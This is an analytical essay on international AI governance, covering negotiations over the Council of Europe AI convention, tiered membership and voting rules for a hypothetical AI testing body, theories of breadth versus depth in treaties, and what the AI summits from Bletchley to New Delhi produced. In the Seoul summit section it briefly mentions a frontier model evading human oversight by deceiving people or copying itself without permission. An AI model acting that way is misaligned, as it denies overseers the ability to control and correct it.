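Only the Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote in the negotiations on its AI convention. Eleven other states took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Yet Hoxtell (2025) found that one of these observers, the United States, dominated the talks along with the European Commission. This finding, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, is based partly on interviews about the negotiations.

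The main dispute was about private companies. The Commission wanted the convention to cover them unless a state chose to exempt them. The United States wanted it to cover only public authorities and companies working for them, unless a state chose to go further. Congress had passed no general law on companies' use of AI, and American negotiators said they could not sign anything else. Canada, Japan and the UK supported the United States, though only the UK among these three had a vote. The talks stalled in January 2024 after the United States and its allies threatened not to sign, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

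Hoxtell concludes that the American approach prevailed. The final text applies automatically to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which. A state must still deal with the risks from these companies, but it has wide discretion over how. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which consists of members of national parliaments, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole".

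The United States argued that the convention should cover national-security uses of AI, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The EU had just excluded them from its own AI law and would not agree, so the convention leaves them out.

The United States had influence because it threatened to stay out of the convention, which would then have lacked the country where most leading developers are based. Costa Rica and Peru had the same observer status, but their absence would have mattered far less to the other states. A tier determines what a state may formally do, but it does not remove differences in power between states.

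Organisations with observer status had less access. Governments drafted the text in a closed group without them and classified the group's documents, so campaigners could not consult their own members about the wording. They still won some points, including a requirement that states assess the effects of AI on human rights and democracy. Companies attended less after the July 2023 draft, by which time they could see that the convention would not burden them much. A body that calls all of these participants "observers" should therefore specify which of them can attend drafting sessions.

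The concession on companies has achieved little so far. The members weakened the text partly to attract countries that are still not bound by it. By 23 October 2026 twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. Five of the eleven observer states had signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

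An observer state that ratifies the convention becomes a party and can take part in the Conference of the Parties, which will oversee the convention. The weight of its vote is still undecided. The parties must agree on voting rules by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, and the EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its members, according to a text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

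### A worked example

A hypothetical body of 50 states that tests frontier AI, with 8 members, 12 associates and 30 observers, might divide rights and duties as follows.

| Right or duty | Members (8) | Associates (12) | Observers (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking at meetings | Yes | Yes | On request |
| Reading drafts | From the first draft | From the first draft | 60 days before a vote |
| Proposing a test | Yes | Yes | Only with an associate's or member's support |
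| Voting | One vote each; six votes adopt a proposal | No vote, but seven associates can demand a second vote | No |
| Seeing dangerous test methods | With security clearance | Summaries only | No |
| Receiving urgent warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Providing staff | At least ten testers | At least two testers | None |
| Using the agreed tests | Required | Required, or explain why not | Optional |

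The associates provide at least 24 of the body's 104 testers, so the members have a practical reason to keep them satisfied. Suppose six members vote to drop a test of how models answer medical questions in Swahili because it is expensive. If seven associates object, the members have to publish a reply giving their reasons and vote again 60 days later. They can still drop the test in the second vote.

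The promotion rule is designed to avoid the Antarctic deadlock. An associate can apply for membership once it has had ten testers for two years. Three outside assessors, whom the members and associates chose together in advance, then check whether it meets published requirements on staff, computer security and the quality of its past tests. They have six months to report. If they approve, the applicant becomes a member 90 days later unless six of the eight members vote against it.

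Suppose Chile joins as an associate in January 2028 and has ten testers a year later. It can apply in January 2031 and could have a vote by October of that year. One member could block its application under consensus, and three could under an ordinary two-thirds vote, but it takes six under this system.

In Antarctica, the same rule would stop Russia from vetoing Canada, but it would also make it harder for Ukraine and its supporters to keep out Belarus. Six of eight is three-quarters, so with 29 consultative parties it would take 22 votes to reject an applicant that had passed the scientific test. Canada would probably get in if the assessors accepted its research. But in 2024 Ukraine and 17 other parties rejected Belarus, according to the Ukrainian research centre that Diplomatic Courier cites. Those 18 votes would not be enough under this rule, so if the assessors accepted Belarus's research,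 it would gain a vote against the wishes of most of the existing voters.

An AI body could reduce this problem by separating voting rights from access to secrets. In the example, a new member sees dangerous test methods only after passing a security check, and it keeps its vote even if it fails. A government that distrusted China could then accept China as a voting member without showing it how to get dangerous instructions out of a model. That government would still have to accept that China's vote could help outvote it, and some governments would refuse.

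Founders should face the same requirements as newcomers. In this body, the assessors check every member every three years, and a member that falls below the standard has a year to meet it again before it becomes an associate. Without these checks, a founder could close its institute and still keep its vote, even though Chile had spent years earning one.

### Who would accept a lower tier?

A government may refuse a lower tier on principle. Many states would see associate status as an insult if former colonial powers held most of the votes, even if the entry test covered only staff and computers. Adan and colleagues warn that formalizing the Network's structure could disappoint countries and companies that expected a higher place. Supporters can reply that some governments prefer a lower tier. Bangladesh chose to be an observer in WAICO when it could have signed as a member. An observer can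 learn how a body works before it takes on any duties, and a small ministry may not have the staff to do more.

That reply fails if countries stay in the lowest tier because they are poor. Ten testers and a secure computing facility would cost little for Germany but a great deal for Malawi. Adan and colleagues propose shared funds to help members with few resources take part in working groups. They also mention regional institutes, which would save each country the cost of its own. If the African Union's 55 members set up an institute together, it could qualify as a full member and give them a shared vote. They would have to agree on how to cast that vote, as the EU's members do, and a country that failed to persuade the others would have no vote of its own.

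Members may also refuse to adopt a fair promotion rule. In the worked example, each member starts with one-eighth of the votes, and its share would fall to one-twentieth if all 12 associates were promoted. Founders would probably accept this only if they needed the associates' staff, data or markets from the beginning. Associates therefore have most influence over the promotion rule before they join, and they would be wise to insist that the founding text include it. A promise to "review the criteria periodically", as in the summit plan, leaves the decision with existing members, who would lose voting share if associates were promoted.

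Observers can also gain influence without accepting any duties, as the United States did in Strasbourg. Excluding such a state from the talks would not solve this, because it could still threaten to stay out of the treaty. The negotiators could have made their concession conditional. For example, the looser rule on companies could have expired after three years if the United States had not ratified by then, with the stricter rule then applying to everyone. The United States might have withdrawn at once, but the other states would not have been left with a weaker treaty and a signature that binds the United States to very little.

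## Do more members slow or weaken decisions?

Small clubs, elected boards and tiered membership all limit how many governments take part in a decision. Their supporters assume that a body with many voting members will struggle to make difficult decisions. This seems right for a body that works by consensus, because each added member is another government that can block a decision.

Suppose each member has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, whatever the others do. In a body of 10, the size of the Network, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99 to the power of 10, or 90 per cent. With WAICO's 38 signatories it is 68 per cent, and with the UN's 193 members it is 14 per cent. If each member's chance is only 80 per cent, the chance that all members of a body of 10 accept is 11 per cent.

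| Members | All accept (99% each) | All accept (80% each) | At least two-thirds accept (80% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 88% |
| 38 | 68% | 0.02% | 97% |
| 193 | 14% | Almost 0% | Over 99.9% |

Under a two-thirds rule, a larger membership makes this proposal more likely to pass, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is more reliable than a small one. A group of ten will sometimes include four opponents, enough to block it, but among 193 members the share in favour will almost always be close to 80 per cent. If average support is below the threshold, a larger membership makes a proposal less likely to pass. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of accepting, a ten-member body will reach two-thirds 38 per cent of the time, but the UN's members will do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

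### How texts get weaker

Like the Antarctic example, the consensus figures assume that governments decide independently, which they rarely do. If the UN's members formed ten blocs and each bloc always took a single position, the 14 per cent figure would rise to 90 per cent. Objections also tend to come from a few governments that care a great deal about the subject, while others let a text they mildly dislike pass. One determined opponent can block a decision whether the body has ten members or 193. A large body is more likely to contain such an opponent, but adding fifty indifferent members would add little risk of a blocked decision.

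Negotiators also rewrite a proposal when they see that it will fail. For example, a draft might oblige developers to let outside experts test a frontier model for 30 days before release. If one government will accept only 10 days and another objects to any fixed number, the chair might change "30 days" to "an appropriate period", which everyone accepts. The body has then reached a decision, but developers can go on as before. In a consensus body, most of the harm from extra members probably comes from weakened decisions like this one, which would not show up in a count of failed proposals.

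Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. She argues that this was a move towards greater opacity. A consensus decision leaves no tally of votes, so the public may never learn which government asked for weaker wording.

Yet rules that allow voting are also common. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that, of 266 organisations in 2004, 44 per cent had majority voting, 18 per cent had weighted voting and 35 per cent required unanimity or consensus. Both findings can be true if many organisations allow votes but seldom hold them. Votes could also be rare in WAICO, whose Council votes only after failing to reach consensus.

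### Who joins matters more than how many

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes an influential argument for starting with few members. It assumes that states want different amounts of cooperation and that members vote on a single policy that applies to all of them. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains this reasoning with a line of eleven states, an example that is easy to adapt to AI.

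Suppose eleven states are discussing how long developers must test a frontier model before release. The strictest state wants a minimum of 11 weeks, the next wants 10, and so on down to 1. Each state already applies its preferred period at home and will accept a common minimum no longer than that. The table shows the longest minimum that can pass.

| Decision rule | All eleven states | The strictest five |
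|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| Two-thirds majority | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Simple majority | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |

Under consensus, the minimum can be no higher than the least demanding member will accept. Leaving out the six least demanding of the eleven states raises it from 1 week to 7, but keeping all eleven and deciding by simple majority raises it to 6. The number of members has no effect of its own in this example. If six more states that each wanted 8 weeks joined the strictest five under consensus, the minimum would stay at 7 weeks, but adding a single state that wanted 1 week would lower it to 1.

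Downs, Rocke and Barsoom propose starting with committed states and admitting others as they become more willing to cooperate. The state that wants 6 weeks would lower the group's consensus minimum if it joined today, but not if it waited to join until it supported 7 weeks.

A stricter rule does not always achieve more. With a simple majority, the five-state minimum of 9 weeks changes practice in only two states and adds a total of 3 weeks of testing, while the eleven-state minimum of 6 weeks changes practice in five states and adds a total of 15 weeks. The value of those 15 weeks depends on where the developers are. Longer tests in the five least demanding states will protect nobody if no frontier developers are based there, but if one of those states hosts a leading developer, its extra weeks may matter more than anything the strict states do.

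Majority voting is also less powerful between states than in a parliament. A district whose representative loses a vote must still obey the law, but as Gilligan points out, a state that loses can refuse to sign. The 6-week minimum therefore lasts only if the five states that wanted a shorter one stay.

*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a more recent model, includes how long agreements last. In it, a coalition can start small and grow large, which is encouraging for the strategy of Downs and his co-authors. But broad, shallow agreements are short-lived, while narrow, deep ones last longer. A body that softened its rules to attract members might still lose those members.

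### Letting members promise different things

Gilligan traces the conflict between breadth and depth to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. In his model, states can take on different commitments. Each state sets its level of an activity that harms the others, such as pollution. It has a preferred level for itself and wants every other state's level to be zero. Its loss is the square of the gap between its actual and preferred levels, plus the sum of the squares of the other states' levels.

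A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty, naming the states it wants to include and a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty yet, and the next proposer is again chosen at random. Once everyone has accepted, members punish any cheating by returning to their preferred levels for a fixed period. The proposer offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply, and keeps the remaining gains.

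In Gilligan's example, four states prefer a level of 1 and a fifth, more reluctant state prefers 2. The table compares a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the reluctant state.

| | No treaty | Treaty of all five | Treaty of the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Each of the three other willing states | 1 | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
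| Total | 6 | 2.182 | 3.465 |

Leaving out the reluctant state makes the treaty shallower. The total rises by more than half, and the three other willing states promise less than they would in the larger treaty. When the reluctant state cuts its level from 2 to 1.34, everyone else gains, so the proposer can ask more of the other three. They agree because they are still better off than without a treaty.

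The result depends partly on the rule that a single refusal stops the treaty. The reluctant state would prefer the four-member treaty, because it could keep its level at 2 and benefit from the others' restraint. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties usually take effect once a substantial number of states has ratified them, so a reluctant state often can stay out and still benefit. The same incentive tempts members to leave the smallest profitable coalition, which makes it unstable.

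His examples suggest where members can make different commitments. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. Together they accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of those chemicals. The protocol's members did not all have to reach the same level of emissions. The euro, by contrast, required a single monetary policy, and its founders worried about broad membership. They set strict conditions on budget deficits and inflation, perhaps to keep out countries that would have wanted a looser policy.

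An AI safety body could ask Germany for twenty testers and Kenya for two, or give countries different deadlines for setting up a system to report incidents. A common test would be harder to vary, because it is meant to make results comparable. Governments could instead keep different tests and recognise one another's. Gilligan suggests that the EU may have turned to mutual recognition partly to avoid the conflict that identical rules create. But if every government accepts every institute's certificate, a developer can go to the institute with the easiest test.

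In Gilligan's model the harms add up, so states can also make up for a reluctant member by cutting their own levels further. That works for many kinds of pollution, but it would work less well for an AI system that nobody can control, because extra caution in four countries might not compensate for a reckless release in a fifth. A treaty that gave a leading producer the loosest limit to make it join could have many members and strict average limits but little effect on the main danger.

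Separate commitments also take time to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a choice between two kinds of waste. A single agreement offers every state the same terms, however hard it will be for each to comply. Separate agreements can fit each state better, but each additional agreement requires more negotiation. A body with 38 members might have to negotiate 38 sets of rules to avoid weakening them.

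### What happened when organisations grew

Comparing large organisations with small ones gives weak evidence about the effects of size, because governments choose the size to suit the task. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the World Health Organization seek very wide membership, while the OECD deliberately restricts its own. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) explains such differences by the kind of problem that states are trying to solve. If members will be strongly tempted to cheat, founders should restrict entry so that they can withhold the benefits from states that contribute nothing. If the main difficulty is how to divide the gains, a wider membership can help by creating more possible trades. A small body's demanding rules may therefore result from its task rather than its size.

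Size also affects other parts of an organisation's design. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that cooperation is harder in larger organisations, and that governments respond by delegating more work to international officials. They also expect the number of members to affect how willing governments are to give up their vetoes. A simple comparison of large and small bodies would therefore confuse the effects of size with those of voting rules and secretariats.

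Sommerer and colleagues deal with much of this problem by comparing each organisation with its own past. They counted the decisions of the main intergovernmental bodies of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011. Their short-term score compares a year's decisions with those of the previous three years, and their long-term score compares them with all earlier years. They used 579 yearly observations to estimate how both scores varied with membership, voting rules and other factors.

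The table gives their main estimates. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. The factors have different units, so the sizes of the estimates can't be compared between rows.

| Factor | Short-term output | Long-term output |
|---|---|---|
| One more member | 0.002 (unclear) | −0.002 (unclear) |
| More majority voting | 0.267 (unclear) | 0.561 |
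| More power for international officials and courts | −0.746 | −0.582 |
| More similar voting by members at the UN | −0.408 (unclear) | 0.004 (unclear) |
| More staff | 0.005 (unclear) | 0.026 (unclear) |

Sommerer and colleagues estimate that an organisation that moved from the lowest quarter of their sample in majority voting to the highest quarter would raise its long-term score by 0.14. Growth from 10 members to 38 would lower the score by about 0.06 on their central estimate, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.22 to a rise of about 0.11. Their data therefore don't clearly show that enlargement reduces the number of decisions, but they also don't rule out a reduction larger than the gain from more majority voting.

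Other versions of the calculation gave mixed results. Extra members raised output when Sommerer and colleagues measured it without a logarithmic scale, but lowered short-term output when they accounted for the previous score. The benefit of majority voting remained in several checks but became unclear when they did not adjust for events that affected all organisations in a given year.

For the UN, Sommerer and colleagues counted the decisions of the Security Council, where only 15 states sit, but apparently used the membership of the whole UN. This probably did not distort their main results much, since they obtained similar ones without the UN and the EU. The UN example does show that an organisation can have far more members than the number of states that make its decisions, which is what an elected board is meant to achieve.

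Diversity of opinion had no clear effect in the main results either, but in the years after the Cold War alone, bodies with more diverse memberships had lower short-term output. Sommerer and colleagues measured diversity by how similarly members vote in the UN General Assembly, which is a rough guide to what governments think about a technical subject. The United States and the UK could vote alike on most UN resolutions and still disagree about how long a developer should wait before releasing a model.

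More surprisingly, organisations that gave more power to international officials and courts produced fewer decisions, perhaps because governments spent time monitoring them. Sommerer and colleagues estimate that a substantial increase in such powers would have reduced the International Whaling Commission's output in 1991 from six resolutions to four. Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design*, views independent officials more favourably, arguing that organisations perform better when states cannot easily use them for narrow national aims. The two findings may be compatible, because Lall studied performance more broadly and, as Sommerer and colleagues note, found benefits only from independence in practice, not on paper.

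Sommerer and colleagues also report a result relevant to plans to admit companies and experts as observers. A large increase in outside groups' access lowered the predicted long-term score by 0.17 in organisations that relied most heavily on consensus, but raised it by 0.24 in those that used the most majority voting. They had expected this pattern, because a single government with a veto can waste whatever outsiders contribute. An AI body that lets developers into its working groups may gain little from their advice if any member can block the result.

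### Speed and depth

Counting decisions does not measure how long each one took, since a body that adopts fifty a year may have spent five months or five years on each. Extra members add some time when everyone expects to speak, as at the UN's Global Dialogue. They may also add bargaining, because ten members form 45 pairs that might need to negotiate and 38 members form 703, though blocs and a good chair can make most of those conversations unnecessary.

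A large body can limit debate to save time. Panke, Hohlstein and Polat compared more than 110 organisations in *Constitutions of international organisations* and found that many of their founding rules provide for deliberation but limit the time for it. Such limits speed up decisions but may make them worse and less legitimate, because delegates have less chance to challenge one another's information. If a body admitted many states in order to hear from them, the limits also work against that aim.

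The number of decisions also doesn't measure how much they demand. Ten resolutions that encourage testing add more to the total than one treaty that requires it. Researchers who used expert surveys to compare regional economic organisations found no relationship between the number of members and how deeply they cooperated. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states find deep cooperation harder in their first trade agreement, because members' preferences differ more, but they expect no such conflict between size and depth in follow-up agreements. Most AI bodies are still at the first-agreement stage.

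Part of the difficulty is that an agreement can be deep in some ways and shallow in others. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call a simple choice between depth and participation "probably misleading" for this reason. An AI treaty could set a precise testing period but provide no inspectors, or provide inspectors to enforce a vague duty of care. A treaty's requirements may also differ from its effects. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a study of the WTO and its predecessor, measures depth by how much membership increases trade between members, whatever they promised. The equivalent for AI would be how much longer developers test their models, or how many releases they delay, because their government belongs to a body.

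The claim that more members damage decisions is therefore weakest on whether a body can reach decisions, because organisations that grew did not clearly make fewer of them. Larger bodies may plausibly decide more slowly, but counts of decisions cannot test this. The claim is most convincing, though mainly in theory, when it means that decisions become less demanding. Even then, it applies only if members must agree to the same rule by consensus and the new member would accept only a weaker rule than any existing member would.

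If Brazil applied to join the Network, the current members could ask whether it would agree to every test that their least demanding member accepts. If so, admitting it should do little more than take up staff time and lengthen meetings. If not, they could expect weaker guidance unless they gave up their vetoes or let Brazil promise less than the others.

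## What consensus-based, non-binding AI forums have produced

The AI summits that governments have held since 2023 show how texts on frontier AI change as more states endorse them. The number of endorsers grew from 29 at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to 91 at the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

No state has a veto at a summit, because the others can go ahead without its signature. If a text gets weaker, it is probably because the host wanted more signatures.

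### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley Park. Its list included Brazil, China, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as well as the G7, and New Zealand joined the declaration a year later, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they promised only to meet again in 2024 and, with no deadline, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies that could differ from country to country.

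The UK and South Korea co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints both. The ministers' list includes Mexico and New Zealand, which were not on the Bletchley list, but omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that China stayed out of the Seoul Declaration but did not rule out taking part in future.

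The ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been. They named two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". But the ministers did not call the thresholds "shared", so each government could have set its own without breaking the commitment.

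Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit in February 2025. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories of the summit's statement. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* counts 61 countries, perhaps because some signed late. China signed this time, but the UK and the United States refused.

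The British government felt that the Paris declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The US government gave no reasons, but CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey also endorsed the Bletchley text but are missing from the Paris list. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that several Bletchley participants besides the UK and the United States refused to sign, though some of these four may just not have got round to signing.

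The Paris signatories did not mention risk thresholds. On safety, they praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and said they would keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They were more concrete on other subjects. For example, founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI projects. The vagueness about frontier AI may therefore be due more to the French hosts' priorities than to the number of signatories. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the reduced talk of existential threats, although they thought the summit had missed an opportunity.

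The British refusal also raises doubts about whether a softer text always attracts more states. If the UK meant what it said, a more demanding text might have won its signature. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that the UK may have been defending the Bletchley agenda. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with, so the UK may also have had reasons it did not state.

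About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. India's IT minister first announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the summit's declaration (Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Three more countries then joined (Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91*). China, the UK and the United States all endorsed it. Nearly 30 participating countries did not, and none seems to have publicly explained why.

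The New Delhi Declaration focuses on access to AI, economic growth and cooperation that respects national sovereignty. Its main initiatives include a charter on spreading access to basic AI tools and a shared collection of useful applications, both voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the summit week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

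One way to compare the four texts is by whether an outsider could later check that the signatories kept their promises. The table uses the ministers' statement for Seoul because the leaders' declaration came from a much smaller group.

| Text | Endorsers | Which of China, the UK and the US endorsed it | Most specific commitment | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 states and the EU | All three | Meet again | 2024 | Kept |
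| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | 27 states and the EU | UK and US | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks | Before the Paris summit | No thresholds in the Paris text |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | China | A platform for public-interest AI; on safety, only to continue existing work | None | Platform launched; the rest is too vague to check |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | All three | Voluntary initiatives, such as the charter on access | None | Too vague to check |

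The two largest groups of endorsers made the vaguest promises about safety, as critics of wide membership would expect. However, the Seoul text was much more specific than the Bletchley text, though the two groups were almost the same size, so something other than size made the difference, perhaps China's absence or six more months of preparation.

Four summits are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other changes. Each summit had a different main host with its own agenda, and the United States changed government between Seoul and Paris. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with vague texts attracting more signatories, because governments decide whether to sign after they have seen the text.

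Even the count of endorsers is misleading, because all 27 EU members signed individually in Paris, compared with six at Bletchley. Of the 36 states on the Paris list that had not been at Bletchley, 21 were EU members, and the EU itself had already signed in 2023. All EU governments approved the Paris text on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Since they acted as a bloc, the 21 additional members probably did not each bring separate demands.

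### The small group behind the summits

Texts from the same summit make a better comparison because they share a host and a date. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they supported testing models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The governments would invest in their own ability to run such tests and planned to share results, where safe, with other countries where the model would be released. This was more specific than the previous day's 29-party declaration. But the host had chosen the smaller group, and the statement refers to cooperation among governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". These governments might have been just as willing to support testing in a larger meeting.

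At Seoul, the 28 parties to the ministers' statement were more specific about risks than the smaller group of leaders. They named severe risks and set a deadline. The leaders' declaration mostly repeated what governments had said at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The leaders' main achievement was the statement of intent attached to their declaration, which led to the Network.

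Membership of this inner group has hardly changed. The ten countries and the EU that discussed testing at Bletchley were the same ones that signed both leaders' texts in Seoul. Nine of these eleven, plus Kenya, then formed the Network. The invitations to one session in 2023 therefore largely determined who belongs to the Network today.

At Bletchley, the group planned to share test results with outsiders as well as members, but the Network's mission statement does not commit members to sharing them even with one another. A larger membership can't explain the change, because the group had shrunk from eleven members to ten in the meantime.

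### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most easily checked promise of the summit series came from companies. At Seoul, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each framework would explain how the company measured severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

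Most of them were late or incomplete. The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, found in February 2025 that more than half of the 16 companies had not met every part of the pledge (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). Four more companies signed before or after that. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research organisation METR, showed in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Six had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents covering only part of what they had promised.

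The six signatories that had not published frameworks included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem was not specifically Chinese. The other three were Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

The Seoul summit can be credited with at most nine of the 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. The Seoul commitments drew on those three. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states in its second key update that more than half of the published or announced frameworks dated from 2025. This is consistent with the Paris deadline having encouraged companies to publish, but the prospect of new laws could have had the same effect.

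The frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 against 65 weighted criteria, many based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied every leading practice among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. The paper also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks.

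In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had made that pledge on its own, but it closely resembled the company's Seoul commitment, and no government could enforce either.

### A report that governments nominate but do not write

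The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley, where governments backed a review of the science of frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit. Ministers there looked forward to the full report before the Paris summit, and it appeared in January 2025. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

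*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the number of countries that contributed to the first full report as 33. More exactly, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. Bengio and the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say on its content. Governments could therefore influence the text by pointing out errors or gaps, but they could not delete findings they disliked.

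This arrangement avoids the main danger of consensus, because adding nominees brings in more comments without adding vetoes. It also made participation easy, and even China, which stayed out of the Network, had an expert on the panel. The drawback is that no government has to accept the conclusions. The Paris summit opened less than two weeks after the first full report was published, and its signatories did not mention thresholds for severe risks.

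Every country that took part in Bengio's report had its own expert to comment on drafts, whereas on the UN's scientific panel only countries with a national among the 40 experts do. But only 30 countries took part in the report, so the UN panel still has a better claim to speak for all countries.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a longer-running example of a forum that screened its members by values. Canada and France led its creation. It began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU, and by the end of 2022 it had 28 countries and the EU. Members had to support the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which include respect for human rights and democratic values. The United States was the last G7 country to join, and US officials presented the partnership as a response to China's approach to AI.

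A council of government representatives set GPAI's direction, and a steering committee that included outside experts helped plan its projects. The experts did most of the work, in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. None of these groups dealt mainly with frontier AI. The groups published many reports, none as influential as the OECD's principles.

GPAI's design helps to explain this. Governments had no duty to respond to the experts' reports. The two centres that supported the experts, in Montreal and Paris, depended largely on money from their host governments. GPAI also competed with the OECD, which housed its secretariat but ran a separate AI programme for many of the same governments. Ministers who wanted advice from like-minded countries could already get it there. None of these problems came from having too many members, and a stricter values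 test would not have solved them.

In July 2024 the members merged GPAI with the OECD's AI work. The new partnership included every OECD member and six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The merger brought in sixteen OECD countries that had never joined GPAI. They probably made decisions only slightly harder, because they already negotiated with most of the other members in the OECD. The six non-OECD countries take part in the partnership but have no seat on the OECD Council, which adopts the organisation's formal acts, including changes to the AI principles.

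GPAI's name soon became less visible. In May 2024, the leaders in Seoul had listed GPAI and the OECD separately among the bodies they wanted to work with. Seven months after the merger, the Paris signatories mentioned the OECD's work but not GPAI.

### The Hiroshima process

The G7 drafted its text in a small group and sought wider support separately. Its seven members and the EU wrote a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and published it in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its recommendations include testing for risks before and after release, reporting serious incidents and protecting models from theft. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group, in which 49 countries and regions expressed support for the G7 process.

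The G7 had already finished the code, so the Friends could not weaken it. But they also had no say in the text, so their support adds little to the code's input legitimacy. Supporting the code required little of them, because its duties fall on companies and few of the Friends have a frontier developer.

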